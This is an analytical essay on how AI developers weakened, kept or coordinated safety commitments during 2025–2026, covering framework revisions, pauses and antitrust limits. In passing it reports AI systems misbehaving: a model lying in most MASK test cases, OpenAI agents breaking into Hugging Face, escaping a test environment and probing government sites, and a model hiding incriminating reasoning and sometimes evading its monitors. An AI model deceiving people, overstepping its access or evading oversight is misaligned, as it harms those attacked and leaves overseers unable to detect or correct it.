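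Google acted first, then OpenAI and then xAI, but this order alone does not show that the later companies followed the earlier ones. Google and OpenAI relied on different exceptions to explain their decisions, and neither cited a competitor. xAI already had a weaker record on safety reporting, so it probably did not need Google's example to release Grok 4 without a report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for not publishing one, which suggests that they still expected companies to do so.

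The lapses did not spread to every release, and reports would have become rarer if developers had been copying each other's lapses. Anthropic published a long system card with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI published one with GPT-5 in August, and Google released a model card with Gemini 3 Pro in November.

Common causes seem more likely than copying. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable reasoning model that alarmed American companies and their investors. In February the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Companies were also releasing models more often, which left less time to test each one. These pressures affected all three companies, and each pressure can explain a rushed launch without any copying. Competition still played a part, since a company can hurry to respond to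 a rival's better model without following that rival's safety practices.

### The Midas Project's findings

The Midas Project examined several cases in which companies seemed to depart from their own safety frameworks. In the most disputed case, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model would pursue aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

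OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the matter before the launch.

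OpenAI's defence has a problem even if its reading of the rule is accepted. If the need for safeguards depends on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure, OpenAI cannot be sure that the model lacks that ability. But the dispute is about how to interpret a rule, and OpenAI did not justify its decision by pointing to a rival with weaker safeguards.

Google faced a similar complaint about an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, released on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found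 the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If so, users had access to that model for seven days before Google published an evaluation.

The clearest breach was xAI's. In August 2025 its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied at least half the time in a test called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Two revisions later, in June 2026, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk.

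These companies departed from different rules, one on misalignment safeguards, one on repeat testing and one on honesty. If they had copied each other directly, they should have departed from similar rules. Instead, each company narrowly interpreted a rule that would have impeded a launch, which better fits commercial pressure or companies loosening their practices independently. They may still have copied each other in a more general way, if they learned from each other that breaking a voluntary rule has few consequences.

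### What the 2026 reviews counted

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, a WBUR radio item that NPR Illinois carried in July 2026, described the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Five companies answered the institute's survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

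The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous levels. Of the nine companies reviewed, only these four and xAI had published a safety framework. The finding covers one type of pledge and does not show how many commitments each company weakened.

One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the dates do not support this as an account of how the other pledges weakened. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's policy change of February 2026, and Google DeepMind added its first one a year before. Of the three other companies, only Meta is known to have made its main changes afterwards. The reviewers also said that "all the developers" need not apply their frameworks strictly when competitors do not, but Williams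 and colleagues found such provisions at only six of the thirteen organisations they examined.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalised companies that publish their models' weights. Mistral thinks customers should choose the controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk. These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the published policies.

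*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) gives a more detailed count, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document or a list of recommendations. The developers also added 173 commitments, so a framework can cover more than before even if many of its old commitments are weaker.

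The radio report said that companies had "quietly" backed away from their protocols, and Zhu's figures partly support this. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. But the accounts omitted even the general subject for only about 33% of the weakened commitments and 30% of the strengthened ones, which is not a meaningful difference.

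Some changes came without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file containing its framework, and the new text no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. A Meta model that had just caught up with a competitor's could then fall outside the framework.

Zhu's method has weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did much of the coding under rules Zhu wrote, and no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it weakened a commitment in one way but strengthened it in another, though excluding these changes lowers the figure only from 75% to 70%. And a count gives a minor change to a review schedule the same weight as dropping a promise to pause.

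### After Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic explained its change partly by pointing to what its rivals were doing. An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. GovAI thought that other companies might use the change as an excuse to loosen their own frameworks, since many had modelled them on Anthropic's. Gallagher predicted that the rest of the industry would follow.

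As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly cited Anthropic's change as a reason for weakening its own policy, but several revised their frameworks during the year. The table gives Zhu's counts, in which "weakened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved elsewhere.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
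| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

If Anthropic's revision had led other developers to weaken their commitments, weakenings should have made up a larger share of their changes in 2026. Excluding Anthropic, that share fell from 76% before 2026 (66 of 87 changes to existing commitments) to 60% in 2026 (61 of 102). The comparison is rough because the two periods cover different companies and Microsoft may have finished its revision before Anthropic announced its own, but it shows no sign of a general shift toward weakening. Google DeepMind's share fell from 74% in its previous revision to 38%, while xAI's rose.

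Meta is the developer that most plausibly followed another. On 8 April, 43 days after Anthropic's change, it replaced its "Do not release" rule for high-risk models with "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous" than the old one.

The change is smaller than the wording suggests. The old rule already required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one still forbids outside deployment without strong evidence that the safeguards achieve this. Meta also had its own reason for the change. It had previously published its models' weights, so it could not enforce filters on how people used them. On the day it revised the framework, it launched Muse Spark, a closed model (Bloomberg, *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*, 2026). A rule that relies on safeguards makes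 more sense for a model that Meta runs itself. OpenAI's framework also already allowed it to deploy High models with sufficient safeguards, so Meta may have been adopting a common rule rather than reacting to Anthropic.

xAI's revision weakened more commitments than any other in the table except Anthropic's. It came four months after Anthropic's, and xAI published no explanation, so nobody can tell from its statements whether Anthropic influenced it. But even if there were no imitation, someone would probably have weakened a framework in that time. Suppose each of the six other developers revises its framework about once a year, and three quarters of revisions mostly weaken it. Each then has about a 25% chance of publishing a weaker version in any four-month period, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 82%.

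Regulation can also make policies looser. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but changed this to at least every twelve. It said it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", and the European Union's code of practice calls for companies to assess their frameworks at least once a year. Companies that used to exceed a legal minimum can thus loosen their policies to match it without copying each other.

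The same difficulty arises with California's law. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with it. OpenAI published a companion document to its own framework about five months later. Anthropic may have set an example, but both companies had to comply with the law.

### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No developer is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower a safeguard. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues described this as something companies might do, but gave no example. GovAI likewise treated Anthropic's old clause, which was removed in February 2026, as an option the company could have used but did not.

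This silence is most informative in OpenAI's case, because the company promises to acknowledge publicly any adjustment it makes under its clause. When critics accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards, it argued that, under the wording of another section, the requirement did not apply. Invoking the clause would have been harder, because OpenAI would have had to confirm that a rival had released a comparable system with weaker protections.

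The record is much less informative about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which could rate a model as less dangerous because of a rival's release without announcing that they had done so. OpenAI likewise did not need to claim an exception to its safeguards when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models in 2025, because it was assessing how much risk the model would add.

The clauses may have spread by imitation. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks that included comparisons with other companies or their models in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause in April. The Seoul summit had set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing frameworks, which explains why so many appeared then, but not why they contained similar provisions. Companies may have copied each other, discussed the problem through their industry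 association, or arrived at the same idea separately because they faced the same competition. Developers seem to have adopted these provisions more readily than they have used them in public.

### Developers that stayed strict

Anthropic did not always follow its rivals. For ten months after OpenAI added its clause, Anthropic kept its implied promise to pause, and in May 2025 it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 while the press was reporting shorter tests at OpenAI. But it had already begun to soften its wording. Zhu found that in October 2024 the company replaced a commitment to pause or delay a model with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when the required safeguards were not ready.

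Google DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened in its 2026 revision, and Meta restricted access to its newest model while other companies were still publishing weights. The two companies may not have been resisting pressure to loosen their practices, however. Meta had spent billions of dollars rebuilding its AI team and had an obvious commercial reason not to give the resulting model away.

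According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Imitation may have played a part, but the American government was also a very large potential customer for all four. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. xAI, by contrast, promised to deploy its systems for the military "without ideological constraints".

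Anthropic did not accept looser terms in this case, although a rival was willing to. It had loosened its rules on military work in general but kept two specific limits, despite the harm to the company. A company can therefore follow its rivals on one safeguard but not on another, which is consistent with the idea that each safeguard has its own adoption threshold.

### Following or loosening at the same time

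The evidence for following is strongest in the months after ChatGPT's release. Google took on more risk in response to a direct competitor, and Anthropic said that the narrowing gap with public models had made it more willing to release its own. Both decisions were about whether to offer a product at all, and in both cases the rival's release was highly visible. Anthropic's February 2026 change is also partial evidence of following, because the company cited competition, though it was responding to what its rivals might do as well as to what they had done.

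The lapses of 2025 and the revisions of 2026 are better explained by companies loosening at the same time than by companies following each other. The companies departed from different rules, gave different reasons, and in some cases loosened before the company they were supposedly following. Competition probably contributed to most of these decisions, but mainly by making every company hurry. That pressure is enough to erode release norms, and persuading a single developer to restore a safeguard would do little to reverse the erosion.

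Outsiders may be missing some cases of following, because companies have little reason to disclose them and a vague clause can hide one completely. Internal records would be better evidence than public statements, because they could show whether a company had decided to drop a safeguard before it learned that a rival had dropped it, and whether anyone had proposed keeping the safeguard if the rival also kept it.

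## The record of restraint

Strict practice could spread in the same ways as loose practice. A developer might adopt a safeguard because a rival has it, because recruits or customers have started asking about it, or because a government wants every company to have one. As with loosening, companies that respond to the same pressure can appear to be copying each other.

### Why safety frameworks spread

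Safety frameworks are the best example of a strict practice that spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months of Anthropic's, although no law required them to.

But before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would add safeguards as their models became more capable. A few days before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on such a policy. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline set in Seoul. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused a race to the top, since shared regulatory pressure could also explain them.

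Government pressure probably explains when companies published their frameworks better than it explains what the frameworks contain. Most companies used Anthropic's arrangement of thresholds and matching safeguards, though they could have met a general request for safety policies with thirteen unrelated documents. The Seoul pledge asked for thresholds, so later companies may have been following the pledge rather than Anthropic, but Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, through the governments that took up the idea.

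Only twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed the pledge had published a framework by October 2025. The thirteenth organisation with a framework, Shanghai AI Lab, had not signed.

A framework is also easier to copy than the safeguards it describes. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz was very happy that OpenAI's first version existed and thought it exceeded expectations. But he found it vague in several places, thought some thresholds were too high, and warned that it relied on the company to honour its spirit.

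Some evidence suggests that the safeguards spread too. Two months after Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, OpenAI applied its High-level biological safeguards to ChatGPT Agent and gave the same reason. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but the two companies' models were also reaching similar ability at about the same time.

### The "race to the top"

In his November essay, Amodei argues that a company can spread strict practice by publishing safety techniques for others to adopt, and by using competition for recruits, customers and good press to make rivals match its conduct. He calls this a "race to the top". His main evidence is that rivals take an interest in a practice once recruits have cited it. He is an executive describing his own company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals.

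The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effects of this dynamic are usually good but worries that it could mislead rivals. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, so a rival may overestimate how much recruits care about them. A rival that became stricter for this reason could reverse course if it later found that few recruits cared.

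His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence while it sets them an example, and that even its own practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts that a leading company speeds up the field, but replies that it also has more influence over its rivals. He concedes that the race to the top also works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

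The disagreement is partly about quantities nobody has measured. Suppose a leading company's example reduces the risk from its rivals' models by 10%, but its pace makes dangerous models arrive a year sooner. If another year of safety research would have reduced the risk by 20%, the industry would be safer with that company in second place.

### From Davos to "Pacing the Frontier"

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He said he thought he would. Amodei, who shared a panel with him, also liked the idea of slower progress but said rival countries made it impractical. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the pace would be a matter for companies like his and Hassabis's to work out between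 themselves, and he was confident they could.

Hassabis's answer was a sort of conditional promise, but a single company or country could release him from it. Amodei was asking the American government to act first. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, he called substantially slowing AI untenable.

Anthropic had become more open to the idea by June. Felstead (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, describes an essay in which the company's research institute discussed recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and builds its own successor. The institute thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and raised the possibility of a pause that companies could verify. Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to one.

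On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,134 signatories that day included staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

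Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Axios described the request as one for an international framework. Signing did not commit any company to anything, but the number of signatories suggests that many people who build these models, and not only their executives, want the option of a slowdown.

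### OpenAI's pause and the release of Astra

OpenAI had more immediate reasons to slow down. According to Fortune (2026), it had taken a week to discover that its model had broken into Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

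On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would also slow the development of Astra because of the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's framework required this. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused parts of development over safety.

These steps were unilateral and required real sacrifices. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Slowing Astra is also one of the few cases where a developer kept a commitment in its framework even though doing so delayed an important product. Still, a company that has failed to notice its own agents attacking someone has good reason to stop and fix its security, even if it cares only about lawsuits and regulators.

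OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its hacking restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which tempted models to break into surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

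OpenAI monitors its models by checking their written reasoning, but this became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI judged the release safe enough because Astra was better behaved overall and had other protections. It accepted a delay and stronger safeguards but did not wait until it had solved the monitoring problem.

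### Amodei's September plan

By early September, developers were under pressure from several sources. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers who sponsored three state laws called the recent incidents a warning shot. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

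In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei called for slower progress. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a similar group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

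Anthropic carried out one part of Amodei's plan alone, by promising independent evaluators permanent access to the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control. Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. His outline did not specify any slowdown that Anthropic would accept if its rivals did the same.

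Three of his rivals, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, quickly and publicly supported his call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the body, which would resemble the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The idea came from Hassabis, who had called in July for the United States to create an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The companies later decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

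Their product and research plans changed less visibly. Google continued preparing its flagship model, Gemini 4, for release. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and incident reporting, but the company's goals still included an automated AI researcher. Such a system is close to what worried Amodei most, though OpenAI planned to use it for alignment research and to keep people involved. Anthropic published a system card for a new model in November.

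None of this contradicts Amodei's plan, since he did not want companies to stop training models. But he gave no schedule that outsiders could use to measure a slowdown. If a company releases a model in November, nobody outside it can tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready in September.

### A second pause at OpenAI

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites over the summer, and hours later it paused training again. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that agents had got out of a secure test environment the previous weekend, so the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident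 in additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses.

OpenAI's condition concerned its own safeguards. The company did not offer to stay paused if others paused too, and neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced a matching pause. Meanwhile, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The proposals of 30 November

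Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November. That day, Amodei disclosed a training delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic, meant mainly to give the company time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. This makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed failures. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead.

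Anthropic also adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. This is a small step, because if the company trained such a model every three months, the wait would cover about 15% of the time, and researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. Amodei also wanted a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and a slower pace in general.

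OpenAI mainly asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, a proposal that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so two models with the same score could pose very different risks.

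Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI proposed no first limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But it had already released a model that could sometimes evade its monitors. Unless OpenAI explains how much evasion would be too much, the suggested threshold restricts the company very little.

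### Actions, conditional promises and requests

The table separates what companies and their leaders did from what they promised or requested. The middle column includes only promises to do something if others did the same.

| 2026 | Done alone | Promised if others did the same | Asked of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos, January | Nothing | Hassabis would support a universal pause | Amodei wanted an end to chip sales to China |
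| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nothing | Nothing | American help in building tools for a slowdown |
| OpenAI, July to September | Two pauses and a delayed, more restricted release | Nothing specific | Shared standards |
| Anthropic, September | Access for outside evaluators | Nothing specific | Common standards and limits on pace |
| Anthropic, November | A training delay, a waiting period and a pause in general releases | Nothing specific | A federal law |
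| OpenAI, November | Nothing new | Nothing specific | Shared limits on capability |

The middle column is nearly empty. Companies that propose shared rules presumably mean to follow them, but they seldom specify what they would give up or what they would want in return. The main exception in 2026 was Anthropic's February policy, which promised to match its competitors' protections if all of them had strong ones. No company appears to have acted on a promise of this kind, because nobody has shown that its conditions have been met. The restraint of 2026 therefore shows that developers will sometimes hold back alone, but it is little evidence of whether they would do so together.

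### Whether developers want restraint but lack assurance

A sympathetic interpretation is that developers want everyone to slow down but don't trust each other to do it. OpenAI argued in November that careful developers need shared rules so that others don't leave them behind. It said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The employees' statement and the quick support for Amodei's plan from his competitors also fit this interpretation.

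But OpenAI and Anthropic both held back without any assurance. They could evidently tolerate a delay of a few weeks, so a lack of trust cannot explain why developers don't take more small steps of this kind. It better explains why they don't pause for longer, since a longer pause could make a company lose its place at the frontier.

Developers also did little to use their restraint to reassure rivals. OpenAI disclosed the details of its two-week summer pause only after the pause had ended, when rivals could no longer match it. It announced the September pause immediately but did not invite anyone to join. A rival that wanted mutual restraint could still have offered to join, but none appears to have done so.

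The companies seem to have influenced each other more through their accidents than through their good example. Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down and urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. Such evidence of danger could make a company stricter even if its rivals stayed lax.

### Whether the statements cost anything

A more cynical interpretation is that calling for a slowdown is good publicity and requires no sacrifice. This is largely true of the remarks at Davos, the employees' statement and the endorsements of Amodei's plan. The president had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", so a company that asked for federal limits ran little risk of having them imposed soon. Aumann's objection applies too, because a company that meant to keep racing would still want its rivals to slow down.

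The companies gave something up when they paused, added monitoring and gave evaluators access, which is hard to explain as publicity alone. But they may have had other motives. OpenAI needed to regain control of its systems, lawmakers were threatening both companies with regulation, and Anthropic used part of its delay to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable property.

Amodei defends Anthropic by pointing to a longer record, saying the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz only partly accepts this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

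### Whether leading firms would gain from the rules

Some critics think the leading companies want rules because rules would hurt their competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they protected. The *Washington Examiner* opinion article "Anthropic Armageddon" argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that restrictions on open models would hurt smaller firms.

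Amodei replied that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He noted that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models (Fortune, 2026). This is a good answer for start-ups but less reassuring for a company just behind the leaders, which might be large enough to fall under the rules but too small to have much influence over them.

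Developers that publish their weights could also find a testing requirement more burdensome, because they cannot monitor users or add filters later. This is a difference in risk as well as a commercial disadvantage, so the requirement can be justified on safety grounds and also help companies that sell access to closed models.

Dave Karpf objected that Anthropic was already winning when it called for a slowdown. Whether a slowdown would protect its lead depends on the rule. If the leader is three months ahead, a speed limit that halves everyone's pace would extend the lead to six months, because the nearest rival would take that long to reach the leader's current position.

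If a capability threshold required every developer to spend four months demonstrating its safeguards before passing it, a leader with a three-month lead would keep that lead, unless rivals could save time by copying its safeguards. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow only the leader. Anthropic's waiting period works this way, and its six-week delay also gave rivals time to catch up. These steps are difficult to explain as attempts to protect Anthropic's lead.

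The objection is stronger against the planned standards body. Its three founders are among the companies it would judge, and they intend to run it without government oversight. They may have chosen this only because the federal government was unwilling to act. But if smaller developers have no say in the standards, they will have reason to suspect that the founders chose tests their own models could pass.

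The three interpretations are compatible, since a company can sincerely want a slowdown, benefit from asking for one and prefer a version that suits it. Developers could make the sympathetic interpretation more convincing by stating the terms on which they would slow down. Anthropic could, for example, offer to extend its six-week delay to twelve weeks if OpenAI and Google DeepMind each accepted a delay of the same length. Anthropic would lose little if they refused.

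## What could make promises to match others credible

If Anthropic offered to extend its training delay in return for matching delays by its rivals, each company would want to know whether the others were complying, whether the deal was legal, and what would happen to a company that cheated. Outside checks could make developers more confident that their rivals were complying, and penalties could discourage cheating. A legal minimum would limit how lax any company could be, whatever the others did.

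### Checking on rivals

Rivals can learn something about a company's safeguards from published risk reports like Anthropic's, but the company selects the evidence, and even a lax company wants to look strict.

Suppose a developer is 60% sure that a rival is strict, and needs to be 67% sure before being strict itself. A strict rival always publishes a reassuring report, and a lax one does so 80% of the time. Such a report should raise the developer's confidence only to 65%, which is not enough. If instead an independent evaluator that is right 80% of the time judged the rival strict, the developer's confidence would rise to 86%.

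Companies can also test each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, they tested only models that were already public, possibly because they feared regulators would object to more. Tests of a public model can show what it refuses to do and how easily users can bypass its filters. They don't show how well the company guards its weights or how it uses models internally. The tester is also a competitor, so it may be keen to publicise flaws, and the other company may be reluctant to share much. A rival could rely on these tests as evidence about the misuse filters on current products, but not about whether the company will keep a promise to delay a future model.

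Evaluators embedded in a company can see much more. Amodei says that Anthropic promised them access in September and has since begun working with them, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has urged similar steps across the industry. With access like an employee's, evaluators could check whether a company had really stopped a training run or finished the tests it had promised. They could also confirm that a secret safeguard worked without revealing its details to competitors. That would make it easier to tell when Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies.

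A rival could rely on embedded evaluators if they were free to publish unfavourable findings and applied the same standard at every company. Anthropic's evaluators have that freedom, but they can't reassure Anthropic about a competitor that has no evaluators. Even if every company had them, a favourable verdict on each of five rivals would, in the example, leave only a 46% chance that all five were strict. If a second independent evaluator agreed about each of them, the chance would rise to 82%.

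Government testers could apply a common standard. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government had not published its new voluntary framework for frontier models, and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. If a developer can't read the requirements, hearing that a rival has met them gives it little assurance.

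Better checks help only with developers that will hold back as long as their rivals do, and may lead those developers to loosen their own practices if a rival turns out to be lax. Evaluators might do best to publish findings about safeguards promptly and be more careful with findings about capabilities, because in some race models developers cut more corners when they know a rival is close behind.

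### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The table shows how the law would probably apply to different kinds of safety cooperation.

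| Conduct | Legal position |
|---|---|
| One company pauses by its own decision | No agreement, so Section 1 does not apply |
| Companies share safety research or reports of incidents | Probably lawful, if they do not also share prices or product plans |
| Companies adopt a common testing standard | Often lawful, but riskier if it shuts out competitors |
| Companies agree to pause or delay models | A court could treat this as a limit on output |

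Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful form of safety cooperation. But companies that agree to pause are agreeing to supply less, and agreements to limit output are a classic antitrust violation. OpenAI's charter has a related problem. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the other company's consent to assist it, and a court might then find that the two companies had an agreement.

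By this reasoning, Anthropic takes less legal risk by promising in its own policy to match its competitors' safeguards than it would by signing a pact with them. A public offer to pause if named rivals do the same is harder to classify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a public call with investors how a price war with its only rival could end. A safety pause has a very different purpose, but a company's lawyers would notice that the offer resembles the one in the Valassis case.

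A safety purpose may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason not to weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that public-safety arguments do badly even under the rule of reason.

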